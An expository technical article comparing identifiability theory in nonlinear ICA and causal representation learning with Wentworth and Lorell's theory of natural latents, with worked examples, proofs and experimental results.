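# Identifiability in causal representation learning and the uniqueness of natural latents

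## Two meanings of a uniquely recoverable hidden variable

In statistics and machine learning, a latent variable is a quantity that a model assumes underlies the data but that the data do not contain. Examples include intelligence, which may underlie a set of test scores, and the temperature of a gas, which underlies the motions of its molecules. Since nobody records a latent directly, the data may be consistent with only one such variable or with many.

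Two bodies of theory deal with this question. The first gives conditions under which a learner can recover the latents that produced the data. It includes nonlinear independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources behind mixed signals, and the related field of causal representation learning, which allows the sources to influence one another. The second is the theory of natural latents, the subject of Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025). It gives conditions under which two modellers who make the same predictions must have a latent in common.

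### Observables, latents and generative models

Suppose a fixed camera photographs a living room many times a day. The observables, written X, are the brightness values of the pixels. Three things change between pictures: the lamp's dimmer setting, how far the window blind is open, and a chair's position along the wall. These are candidate latents, written Z = (Z1, Z2, Z3). A generative model consists of a probability distribution over the latents (how often the lamp is bright or the chair stands by the door) and a mixing function f that turns the latents' values into a picture, so that X = f(Z). Most of the theory assumes that f is invertible, which here means that no two combinations of latent values give the same picture. Many versions add noise to f(Z).

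The model's predictions about pictures come from averaging over the latents:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

Ordinary training fits only p(x) to the data. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) points out that even a perfect fit gives no general guarantee about the latent distribution the model has learned.

In the living room example, a second modeller might replace the dimmer setting and the blind opening with their sum and difference, then convert these back into the two settings before applying f. This model produces the same pictures with the same frequencies, but it has no variable for the lamp. Moran and Aragam (2026) make the general argument in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*. For any invertible function m, f(z) = f(m⁻¹(m(z))), so m(z) can replace z as the latent unless the modeller restricts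 either the mixing function or the distribution of the latents. They add that this is harmless if the goal is only to generate realistic pictures, which requires only p(x), but is an obstacle to understanding what produced them.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a smaller example. A computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if z is zero or more. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. With μ = 1 and σ = 2 it is about 69%, and with μ = 10 and σ = 20 it is exactly the same, so no number of tosses can distinguish these settings. If the model's only parameter were instead the probability of heads, the long-run frequency of heads would determine it.

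### Identifiability and its degrees

Write θ for everything that the modeller leaves open, such as the mixing function and the distribution of the latents. A model is identifiable if, for any two values of θ,

p_θ₁(x) = p_θ₂(x) for all x implies θ₁ = θ₂.

Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model, not of any estimation method. An algorithm may still fail on an identifiable model because it has too little data or its search gets stuck. The definition concerns parameters, and it extends easily to latents only when there is no noise, because anyone who knows f can then invert it to compute Z from X. With noise, one can recover at most the probability distribution of Z given X.

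The data can never guarantee strict equality. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) explains that because the latents are unobserved, their order is arbitrary, and the mixing function can absorb any invertible change in the scale of each one. Khemakhem and colleagues therefore define identifiability up to an equivalence relation, written ~, by weakening the implication's conclusion from θ₁ = θ₂ to θ₁ ~ θ₂. Under this definition, the data determine only which equivalence class a model belongs to.

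A theorem's usefulness depends on the size of these classes. The table lists the usual ones, roughly from strong to weak. Ẑ stands for the learned latents, Z for the original ones, and π for a reordering.

| What remains open | Relation between learned and original latents | In the living room |
|---|---|---|
| Order and scale | Ẑ_j = a_j Z_π(j) + b_j, with a_j ≠ 0 | One coordinate is the dimmer setting, perhaps in other units or reversed |
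| Order and an invertible function of each latent | Ẑ_j = h_j(Z_π(j)) | One coordinate depends on the dimmer alone, perhaps on a logarithmic scale |
| An invertible function of each block | Ẑ_B = h_B(Z_B) | Two coordinates jointly hold dimmer and blind, and a third holds the chair |
| An invertible linear map | Ẑ = AZ + b | Each coordinate may be a weighted sum of dimmer, blind and chair |
| Any bijection | Ẑ = m(Z) | The coordinates hold the same information in any arrangement whatever |

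*Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) uses identifiability up to the order and scale of the latents. Component-wise identifiability, which Moran and Aragam call "disentanglement", means recovering the latents up to their order and an invertible function of each one. Block-identifiability separates a group of latents from the rest but allows any mixing within the group. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, call it weaker but often more realistic.

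A linear map preserves all the information, so a simple regression on the learned coordinates could still extract the dimmer setting, but there may be no single coordinate that corresponds to anything in the room. *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2023) therefore notes that linear equivalence guarantees only that the learned representation captures the true one. Recovery up to an arbitrary bijection is almost useless as a standard, because when f is invertible, the raw picture is already a bijective transformation of the latents, and a learner that did nothing would meet it.

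The rows are only roughly ordered. Component-wise recovery implies recovery of any block, but neither block-identifiability nor linear identifiability implies the other. A linear map can mix the chair with the lamp, which block-identifiability forbids, and block-identifiability allows nonlinear mixing of the lamp and blind, which linearity forbids. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) observe in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that definitions of identifiability also differ across the field. Their "affine-identification" refines component-wise recovery and is stronger than the linear class in the table.

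Experiments by Li and colleagues show the gap between holding information and separating it. They trained networks on CausalVerse, a synthetic benchmark that records the true latents. On its robotics videos, which have 57 latents, a standard reconstruction method scored 0.82 on the coefficient of determination, which measures how much of the variation in the true latents the learned ones account for. It scored only 0.25 on the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each learned coordinate with a single true latent. The network plausibly retained most of the information but spread it across its coordinates.

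Causal representation learning also aims to recover the graph of causes and effects among the latents. Moran and Aragam treat this separately, as causal identifiability, because knowing the variables does not determine the graph. For example, the joint distribution of two dependent latents is compatible with an arrow in either direction.

### Mediators, redunds and natural latents

The theory of natural latents works with observables that come in at least two parts, X1 and X2, and its definitions use conditional independence and entropy. X1 and X2 are conditionally independent given a latent Λ if

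P(x1, x2 | λ) = P(x1 | λ) P(x2 | λ),

so that for someone who already knows Λ, learning X1 changes no probability for X2. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits: H(Λ) = −Σ P(λ) log₂ P(λ), which comes to one bit for a fair coin toss and three bits for a choice among eight equally likely options. The conditional entropy H(Λ | X) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains, on average, after one learns X. It is zero exactly when X determines Λ.

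Wentworth and Lorell call Λ a mediator if the observables are independent given Λ. For example, when a die of unknown bias is rolled many times, the bias is a mediator because the rolls carry information about each other only through what they reveal about the bias. They call Λ a redund if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f_i(X_i) for each i, or equivalently H(Λ | X_i) = 0. Their example is a bicycle's colour, to the extent that one can infer it from any small patch of a photograph of the bicycle. A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund over the same observables.

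Either condition is easy to satisfy by itself. A constant is trivially a redund, and X1 is trivially a mediator between X1 and X2, because someone who already knows X1 learns nothing more about X2 from seeing it again. Satisfying both conditions is harder, because a mediator must contain everything that the parts share and a redund can contain nothing else.

The standard example is two small, widely separated chunks of a gas at thermal equilibrium in a container. X1 is the complete low-level state of one chunk (the position and velocity of every molecule), and X2 is that of the other. When the temperature is unknown, the chunks carry information about each other, because fast molecules in one make fast molecules in the other more likely. Chaotic motion removes nearly all other correlation between distant chunks, so someone who knows the temperature learns practically nothing about one chunk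 from the other. This makes temperature a mediator. Temperature is also a redund, because each chunk has enough molecules to give a precise estimate of it.

Two other candidates each meet only one of the two conditions. The exact state of one chunk is a mediator but not a redund, because the other chunk does not come close to determining it. Whether the gas is hotter than 20 °C is a redund, except very close to the threshold, but it is not a mediator. Someone who knows only that the gas is hotter than 20 °C can still learn from one chunk whether the other is nearer 25 °C or 80 °C.

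Even for temperature, the conditions hold only approximately, because a finite chunk gives the temperature only to finite precision. Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow an error of ε bits. A latent is approximately a redund if H(Λ | X_i) ≤ ε for every i. It is approximately a mediator if the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true joint distribution from the one that conditional independence would imply is at most ε. With two observables, this divergence is the information that X1 still provides about X2 after one learns Λ. For a given ε, some distributions over the observables have no natural latent, even approximately.

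### Recovery of the truth and agreement between modellers

Identifiability theorems are about recovering what actually generated the data. Khemakhem and colleagues write θ* for the "true but unknown" parameters behind the data, and Li and colleagues describe identifiability as a relation between a learned representation and the ground-truth causal factors. The theorems therefore depend heavily on the assumption that the process behind the data belongs to the stated class of models. This is unproblematic in the living room example, because there really is a dimmer, a blind and a chair. It is less clear that there is any fact about which variables generated a set of intelligence-test scores.

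Wentworth and Lorell use no such target. They consider two modellers, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a generative model of the same environment. Both divide the observables into the same two parts, X1 and X2, and assign them the same probabilities, and each has a latent that mediates between the parts. Their latents may otherwise differ. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

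The two approaches are closer in their formal definitions than in their aims. The following comparison is an inference from those definitions, not a published result. The implication from p_θ₁ = p_θ₂ to θ₁ ~ θ₂ compares two models that make the same predictions, as Alice's and Bob's do. It concerns the true process only if one of the models is assumed to be the process that generated the data. A larger difference is which models must satisfy the assumptions. An identifiability theorem requires both models to belong to the restricted class, and each set of latents is then an invertible function of the other, at least in the noiseless case. Alice's guarantee requires her latent to be natural, while Bob's need only mediate. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's, but Bob's may contain a great deal that hers lacks.

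The simulated coin illustrates both ideas. Suppose someone chooses μ and σ at random and holds them fixed for 2,000 tosses. Given the ratio μ/σ, the tosses are independent, and either half of the run yields a good estimate of the ratio, so it is an approximate natural latent over the two halves. The ratio is also exactly what the tosses identify about μ and σ. The pair (μ, σ) is a mediator too, but it includes the overall scale, which no number of tosses can reveal. The computer's memory holds a true value of σ, but neither theory offers a way to recover it from the tosses.

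### A person's concept inside a more detailed model

A person who calls a room warm is using a coarse variable, while a physicist's simulation of the same air may track individual molecules. Whether the person's concept is present somewhere in the simulation is a question about how two models relate, and neither has to be the true one. Wentworth and Lorell raise this question about people and AI systems, people from different cultures, and old scientific theories and their successors. They trace the difficulty to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who pointed out that theories with identical observable consequences might differ entirely in their internal structure. In their set-up, if the person's variable is a natural latent over two parts of the world, it is a function of the latents of any model that makes the same predictions about those parts and whose latents mediate between them, however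 detailed that model is.

Even if a theorem guarantees that the coordinates of a learned representation match the true generating variables one for one, we would still need to work out how the person's concept relates to those variables. The concept might be one of them, a function of several, or none of them. Moran and Aragam warn that identifiability is not sufficient for interpretability. They note that principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data, yields well-defined factors that often have no clear meaning, and that even a word like "size" may refer to physical size, file size or population size. A concept might also correspond to a block of variables. Yao and colleagues note that blocks and the causal links between them can, under mild structural assumptions, form a coarser causal model that is consistent with the detailed one.

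Even when two modellers make the same predictions, the guarantee is only that a function from the detailed latents to the concept exists, and this function may be long and hard to find. Wentworth and Lorell concede that people who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which natural latents over which parts of the world. The requirement of equal predictions is also more demanding than it looks, because people usually build a detailed model to predict better than they could without it. But the predictions need to match only on the chosen observables. A person and a molecular simulation can predict the same readings for two thermometers at opposite ends of a room while their predictions differ about almost everything else in it.

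## Why unlabelled data do not fix independent components

Independent component analysis assumes that the latents, called sources, vary independently. In the living room, this means the dimmer setting gives no information about the blind's position. Whether independence is enough to recover the sources depends on what the modeller assumes about the mixing function.

### Linear mixing and non-Gaussian sources

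The standard illustration is a cocktail party where several people talk at once and each microphone records a different mixture of their voices. The task is to recover the separate voices. The linear version models the recordings as X = AZ, where A is an unknown invertible matrix and the sources Z are independent. The distribution of the recordings determines the sources up to order and scale, provided that at most one source is Gaussian.

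Gaussian sources fail because their joint distribution looks the same from every angle. Suppose Z1 and Z2 are independent standard normal variables, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

W1 = (Z1 − Z2)/√2 and W2 = (Z1 + Z2)/√2

Each new variable has mean zero and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so W1 and W2 are again two independent standard normal variables. Yet each has a correlation of about 0.71 in absolute value with both Z1 and Z2. Anyone who observes a mixture of Z1 and Z2 can describe it equally well as a mixture of W1 and W2.

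The same rotation can be detected when the sources are uniform between −1 and 1. Their values fill a square, which the rotation turns into a diamond. W1 and W2 are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because W2 reaches its maximum only when both sources equal 1, and W1 is then zero.

Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the general pattern through the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian combinations of the recordings are the sources. They also give a short proof, which is especially simple for two sources. A linear preprocessing step can make the recordings uncorrelated with unit variance, after which only a rotation by some angle θ remains unknown (apart from reflections, which do no harm). Suppose that the rotated variables are independent too. The logarithm of their joint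 density is then a function of one variable plus a function of the other, so its mixed second derivative is zero. If g1 and g2 are the logarithms of the two source densities, this condition becomes

cos θ sin θ [g1″(z1) − g2″(z2)] = 0 for all z1 and z2.

Unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, the bracket must be zero everywhere. Since z1 can change while z2 stays fixed, both second derivatives must then be constant, which is true only for Gaussian densities. So if either source is non-Gaussian, θ must be a multiple of 90 degrees, and the rotation can only swap the sources or reverse their signs.

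### Two ways to build rival sources

This guarantee disappears once the mixing function may be any smooth invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are then always infinitely many solutions, and they published a fuller treatment in 1999. They built on a construction that the statistician Georges Darmois had found in the early 1950s. For two observables it defines

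U1 = P(X1 ≤ x1) and U2 = P(X2 ≤ x2 | X1 = x1).

U1 is the percentile rank of X1, written as a fraction. U2 is the rank of X2 among the cases that share a value of X1. The rank of a continuous variable is uniform between 0 and 1, since, for example, 30% of cases fall in the lowest 30%. U2 is therefore uniform within each such group, which makes it independent of X1 and so of U1. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) notes that the construction is invertible, because each distribution function is one-to-one. U1 determines X1, and X1 and U2 together determine X2. This inverse is the mixing function of a rival model whose sources are U1 and U2.

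A simple calculation shows what such a rival looks like. Replace the living-room camera with two light meters, and let the lamp's output Z1 and the light from the window Z2 be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The first meter records X1 = Z1 + Z2, and the second, which is next to the window, records X2 = Z2. When the total is at most 1, the Darmois variables are

U1 = (Z1 + Z2)²/2 and U2 = Z2/(Z1 + Z2).

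U1 is a rescaled measure of total brightness, and U2 is the window's share of the light. In brighter rooms, U2 is instead (1 − Z1)/(2 − Z1 − Z2). With the lamp at 0.3 and the window at 0.5, U1 is 0.32 and U2 is 0.625, and these two numbers determine the meter readings, 0.8 and 0.5. U1 and U2 are independent and uniform, just as the lamp and the window are. Because the mixing here is linear and the sources are non-Gaussian, a modeller who assumed linearity would recover the lamp and the window, but one who allowed nonlinear mixing would have no reason to prefer them to U1 and U2.

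The construction takes X1 itself as its first component. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this result absurd, because any observable would count as an independent component if independence were the only criterion. Taking the observables in a different order gives a different solution. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) add in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that the construction yields independent components even if the original sources were dependent. Finding independent components is therefore no evidence that independent sources produced the data.

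The second construction uses the symmetry that defeats linear analysis for Gaussian sources. Nonlinear functions can give a source any continuous distribution, so the modeller can make it Gaussian, rotate and then undo the change. Let F1 and F2 be the distribution functions of the sources, and let Φ be that of the standard normal distribution. The steps are:

1. Compute G_i = Φ⁻¹(F_i(Z_i)) for each source. G1 and G2 are independent standard normal variables.
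2. Rotate G1 and G2 by any angle to get two new independent standard normal variables, G1′ and G2′.
3. Compute Z_i′ = F_i⁻¹(Φ(G_i′)), which restores the original distribution of each source.

If the modeller also changes the mixing function so that it first reverses these steps, the distribution of the observables stays the same. For example, suppose the sources are uniform, the lamp and the window are both at 0.84, and the rotation is 45 degrees. Converting to Gaussian values gives about (1, 1), rotating gives about (0, 1.41), and converting back gives new sources of about (0.50, 0.92). If only the window's light changes, dropping to 0.50, both new sources change, to about (0.76, 0.76). Every angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees gives an alternative model that fits the data equally well but mixes the lamp and the window in this way.

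### The same information, split differently

Each set of rival sources is a one-to-one function of the observables, and so of the true sources. Anything a person could work out from the lamp and the window, they could also work out from total brightness and the window's share of it. The rivals carry all the information, so the modeller loses only the division into components. This is recovery up to any bijection, the last row of the earlier table.

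Mediation does not help to choose between the divisions, because any latent that determines both observables trivially mediates between them. Natural latents are also unique only up to a one-to-one function, so their uniqueness does not determine how to divide a latent into components.

Someone who took U1 to be the lamp and used the rival model to picture a brighter lamp would get a room in which the window's light had changed too.

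### The 2019 theorem and experiment

Machine-learning researchers rediscovered the problem under the name "disentanglement". By 2018 several groups had proposed methods that they hoped would learn one coordinate for each factor of variation from unlabelled pictures. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) responded with a theorem and a large experiment in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, which appeared at a conference in 2019.

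By the theorem, any two or more independent latents with a density have infinitely many one-to-one transformations that preserve their joint distribution while making every new latent depend on every old one. The proof is the rotation argument, with a matrix that has no zero entries. A method that uses only the observables cannot distinguish the old latents from the new ones, so a representation that matches one set must mix the latents in the other.

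For the experiment, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of six methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven data sets. All the methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, which trains one network to compress a picture into a few coordinates (ten in this study) and another to reconstruct the picture from them. The researchers used data sets of simple pictures, such as sprites and toy cars, whose true factors they knew, and scored how well each model had separated these factors using six metrics.

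The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the researchers attributed the rest to the random seed. In many cases, a lucky seed made a run with a poor setting score higher than one with a good setting. The researchers found no way to pick out the good runs without labels, since reconstruction error and similar measures showed no clear relation to the scores. They also tried reusing the settings that had scored best elsewhere, which did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when the metric and data set stayed the same, but in only 54.9% when both changed.

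The experiment is consistent with the theorem but does not test it directly. The theorem concerns infinite data and arbitrary models, whereas networks trained on finite data have inductive biases, and results can also vary between seeds because training gets stuck in different local optima. The experiment is stronger evidence of a practical problem, since methods that penalised dependence between coordinates did not reliably find the factors, and someone without labels could not have told when they had.

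### Which restrictions are enough

The theorem applies to arbitrary generative models, so it does not show that identifiability is always impossible without supervision, as people often summarize it. Locatello and colleagues wrote that real processes may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. It is harder to determine which structure is enough for identifiability.

Restricting the latents' distribution does not identify them if the mixing function remains arbitrary. In the light-meter example, the true sources and the alternatives have the same distribution, so even a modeller who knew this distribution in advance could not choose between them.

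Requiring latents to have independent support is not enough to identify them, although Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan published a claim in 2021 that it was. Latents have independent support when every combination of their individually possible values is itself possible. For example, the values of two such latents might fill a square. Wang and Jordan claimed that any two continuous, bounded representations that carry the same information and have independent support agree up to order and an invertible function of each coordinate.

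*On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample. It starts with two latents that are uniform on the square from −1 to 1, and a circle of radius c < 1 around the centre. A map leaves every point outside the circle in place and rotates each point inside it by the angle a(r − c), where r is the point's distance from the centre and a is a fixed non-zero number. The angle shrinks to zero at the circle, so the map is continuous, and replacing a with −a reverses it. The new latents are still uniform on the square, so they satisfy all the assumptions of the claim, but each one depends on both old latents. The paper's example uses c = 0.9 and a = 3.6, which rotates points about 0.46 from the centre by a quarter turn. The first new latent therefore depends only on the first old latent near the edge of the square, and only on the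 second at that distance.

Wang and Jordan acknowledged the problem and added an assumption in February 2022. Ghosh and colleagues were not satisfied, because the assumption constrains how two alternative representations relate, and it was unclear what it would mean for the process that generates the data.

### A mixture of Gaussians and a piecewise affine function

*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) proves a positive result by restricting both the latents and the mixing function. The latents follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions, so their values form clusters, whose number may be unknown. The mixing function is piecewise affine, meaning it divides the latent space into regions and is linear plus a constant in each. Neural networks built from rectified linear units, a standard component, compute such functions.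 The function must also be invertible on at least a small part of the data and must not collapse too much of the latent space. Under these conditions, the data determine the latents' distribution up to an affine transformation, which is an invertible linear map plus a shift.

The reasoning can be sketched as follows. Suppose two such models produce the same distribution of observables.

1. Choose a small region of the data where both mixing functions are invertible and affine. In that region, the second model's latents are an affine function h of the first model's.
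2. An affine function turns a mixture of Gaussians into another mixture of Gaussians. So h applied to the first model's latents, and the second model's latents, are two Gaussian mixtures whose densities agree on a small region.
3. The density of a Gaussian mixture is an analytic function, which means that its values on any small region fix its values everywhere. The two mixtures are therefore identical.

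The rotations in the second construction fail at the first step unless the sources are already Gaussian, because making a non-Gaussian source Gaussian and then changing it back bends the latent space in a way that no piecewise affine function can undo.

An affine transformation can still blend the lamp with the blind. To separate them, Kivva and colleagues add two conditions. The latents must be independent within each cluster, and for some pair of clusters, the ratio of a latent's variance in one to its variance in the other must be different for every latent. Suppose the lamp's dimmer has variance 1 and the blind has variance 4 by day, and these are reversed at night. The day-to-night ratios are then 1/4 for the dimmer and 4 for the blind. A 45-degree rotation would give the new coordinates a covariance of −1.5 by day and +1.5 at night, which violates independence within the clusters, even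 though the covariances cancel if both clusters are equally common.

To prove this step in general, let D1 and D2 be the covariance matrices of the two clusters, which are diagonal because the latents are independent within each cluster, and let M be the linear part of h. If the new latents are also independent within each cluster, then M D1 D2⁻¹ M⁻¹ must be diagonal. The diagonal entries of D1 D2⁻¹ are all different, so M can only reorder and rescale the axes. The modeller doesn't need to know which pictures were taken at night. If the data did include that label, it would be an auxiliary variable.

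Neither restriction is enough on its own. With an arbitrary mixing function, any two Gaussian mixtures can produce the same data, and with an arbitrary latent distribution, so can any two invertible piecewise affine functions. Kivva and colleagues also trained a related model ten times on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The learned coordinates had an average correlation of 0.70 between runs when compared one to one, and 0.91 after a linear alignment. These correlations measure agreement between runs rather than recovery of the true latents, which are unknown for handwritten digits.

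Piecewise affine models can approximate any distribution, so a good fit is not evidence that a piecewise affine function produced the data. Kivva and colleagues acknowledge that the piecewise affine assumption may not describe real problems accurately.

### Restrictions on how each latent acts

Other restrictions concern the effect of each latent on the observables. Gresele and colleagues propose that nature does not tune the influence of one source to that of another. They express this as a condition on the partial derivatives of the mixing function: small changes in different sources should move the observables in directions at right angles to one another. Equivalently, for n sources,

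log |det J| = Σ log ‖∂f/∂z_i‖,

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives and the sum runs over the sources. Whenever the observables are dependent, every Darmois solution violates this condition. For mixing functions that preserve angles, so do nearly all the rotation rivals, as long as at least one source is non-Gaussian. In simulations with 1,000 random mixing functions of two sources, all the learned Darmois solutions showed clear violations. Ghosh and colleagues, who include four of the five researchers behind this proposal, nevertheless call it only a first step, because excluding two known families of rivals does not exclude all of them. The condition can also reject the truth. In the light-meter example, the lamp moves the readings in the direction (1, 0) and the window moves them in the direction (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart.

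Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, instead require sparse connections between sources and observables. For each source, some set of observables must have only that source in common. Three lamps and three meters satisfy this if the first meter responds to lamps 1 and 2, the second to lamps 2 and 3, and the third to lamps 1 and 3. Lamp 2, for instance, is the only one that affects both of the first two meters. The learner then chooses, from the models that fit the data, one with the fewest connections. Under some further conditions, this recovers the independent sources up to their order and an invertible function of each.

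Intuitively, mixing the sources usually adds connections, but counting connections is not always enough. The following check is derived from the definitions and is not a published result. In a Darmois solution for the three meters, the first meter depends on one source, the second on two and the third on three. This gives six connections, the same number as in the true model. The theorem still holds because this solution violates one of its technical assumptions about the true and learned mixing functions.

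*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2026) gives a criterion that excludes this rival more directly. In both the learned model and the true one, the set of observables that one latent affects must not contain the set that another affects. The lamps meet this criterion because each affects a different pair of meters, but the Darmois sources do not, because the first affects all three. With further conditions on sparsity and on cancellation between effects, the criterion identifies the latents without assuming that they are statistically independent, so it also applies if people tend to dim the lamp when they open the blind. Latents may affect some of the same pixels, as happens with shadows and reflections, but the criterion fails if a lamp brightens the whole living room, because the lamp then affects every pixel that the chair does.

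## How mediation and redundancy make two latents agree

Each positive result in the last section restricts the latents' distribution, the mixing function or the way each latent affects the observables. Wentworth and Lorell restrict none of these. They start with the observables divided into parts, and their theorem concerns what the parts have in common.

Two modellers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X1 and X2, and each has a latent that mediates between the two parts. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, because any mediator determines any redund.

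### Why a mediator determines every redund

Let M be a mediator and R a redund, so that R = f1(X1) = f2(X2). For someone who knows that M has the value m, X1 and X2 are independent. Any function of X1 is then independent of any function of X2, so f1(X1) is independent of f2(X2). But these are the same variable, so for every value r,

P(R = r | m) = P(f1(X1) = r and f2(X2) = r | m) = P(R = r | m)²

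Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so a discrete R has just one possible value given m. M therefore determines R.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier treatment of the same result, compares the mediator to a pipe between X1 and X2. If the same information is present at both ends and the pipe is the only connection, the information must have gone through the pipe. In the gas example, the temperature is the pipe. Since either chunk alone reveals whether the gas is hotter than 20 °C, the temperature must reveal it too.

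### The error bound

A similar result holds when M and R meet their conditions only approximately. The mediation error for two observables is the conditional mutual information, written I(X1; X2 | M). In general,

I(A; B | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | B, C),

which is the drop in uncertainty about A when someone who already knows C also learns B. Suppose that I(X1; X2 | M) ≤ d, and that H(R | X1) and H(R | X2) are both at most e. Then H(R | M) ≤ d + 2e, by the following steps:

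1. H(R | M) = H(R | M, X1) + I(R; X1 | M)
2. ≤ e + I(R; X1 | M)
3. ≤ e + I(R, X2; X1 | M)
4. = e + I(X2; X1 | M) + I(R; X1 | M, X2)
5. ≤ e + d + e

Line 1 rearranges the definition of conditional mutual information. Line 2 holds because extra knowledge never increases entropy on average, so H(R | M, X1) ≤ H(R | X1) ≤ e. Line 3 holds because R and X2 together provide at least as much information about X1 as R alone. Line 4 uses the chain rule to split that information into what X2 provides and what R adds. In line 5, the first term is at most d by assumption. The second is at most H(R | M, X2), because information about R can't exceed the remaining uncertainty about R, and H(R | M, X2) ≤ H(R | X2) ≤ e.

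Wentworth and Lorell obtain the same bound with diagrams. They draw M between X1 and X2, attach one copy of R to X1 and another to X2, then remove X1 and X2. This leaves two copies of R that are independent given M, which is possible only if M determines R. Each attachment adds its redundancy error to the total.

M and R come from different models, so defining H(R | M) requires choosing a joint distribution over them. The proof works for any joint distribution consistent with both models, because d depends only on how M relates to the observables, and e only on how R does. In the exact case, an obvious choice is to have Bob compute f1(X1) inside his own model and treat the result as Alice's latent.

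For discrete variables, a low conditional entropy H(R | M) implies that some function of M equals R with high probability, although *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* warns that it may not. Someone who knows M and guesses the most likely value of R is right with probability at least 2 to the power −H(R | M), which is about 93% when H(R | M) is 0.1 bits. For a continuous latent such as temperature, one must first round the values, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits.

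### The median of a thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with Carol, who flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 flips, X1 and then X2. The mediator M is the coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, which Carol thinks is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The redund R is the median of the first batch, which is heads if at least half the flips were heads.

The flips are independent given the bias, so d = 0. The first batch determines its own median, so H(R | X1) = 0. The second batch usually has the same median, except when the coin is nearly fair and the numbers of heads in the two batches fall on different sides of 500. To find H(R | X2), Wentworth and Lorell take each possible number of heads in the second batch, calculate the probability that the first batch had a majority of tails, and average the resulting entropies, which gives 0.058 bits.

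A rough calculation supports this figure. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of 0.06. The uncertainty in that range is about one bit, so the average is 0.06 bits.

With e = 0.058, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. This bound counts the second batch's redundancy error twice, although the first batch has none. Keeping the two errors separate, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise, reduces the bound to 0.058 bits. A normal approximation that is not in their paper gives a true value of about 0.04 bits for H(R | M).

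The bias nearly determines the median, but a median of heads is compatible with almost any bias from one half to 1. The median is an approximate redund but not a mediator, so it is not a natural latent.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

Suppose a latent N is natural. Since N is a redund, every mediator determines it, so N is the smallest mediator. Since N is a mediator, it determines every redund, so it is also the largest redund. If N and N′ are both natural over the same two parts, each determines the other, so they are the same variable with different labels. If both latents have errors of at most d and e, H(N | N′) and H(N′ | N) are each at most d + 2e.

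These results also give the size of an exact natural latent. Because N is a function of X1, the chain rule gives

I(X1; X2) = I(N; X2) + I(X1; X2 | N).

The first term on the right is H(N), since X2 determines N, and the second is zero, since N mediates. N therefore contains as many bits as X1 and X2 share, which is the most entropy a redund can have and the least a mediator can have.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that both properties would lead very different systems to use the same latent. A system that predicts one part of the world from another, but can pass only limited information between the two, has a reason to keep only the smallest mediator. A system that must work even when some inputs are unreliable has a reason to track information that several inputs contain. They offer this as intuition, and the theorem does not imply that any particular system will learn a natural latent.

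### Why no other mediator gives the guarantee

If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is a mediator, then hers is a function of his, because a natural latent is a redund. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice's latent is natural if it is a mediator and is a function of every mediator Bob could use.

Bob can use X1 itself as his latent, because X1 trivially mediates between X1 and X2. Alice's guarantee must cover this case, so X1 must determine her latent. Bob could also use X2, so X2 must determine her latent too. Her latent is therefore a redund, and since it already mediates, it is natural. The same argument works with errors. If Alice can guarantee that her latent has at most ε bits of entropy given any mediator, then it has at most ε bits given X1 alone and given X2 alone.

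The argument requires a guarantee that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's for every possible Bob, since with one particular Bob this could be luck. For example, if both use the exact state of the first chunk of gas as their latent, hers is a function of his even though it is not natural. If Bob used the second chunk instead, the translation would fail.

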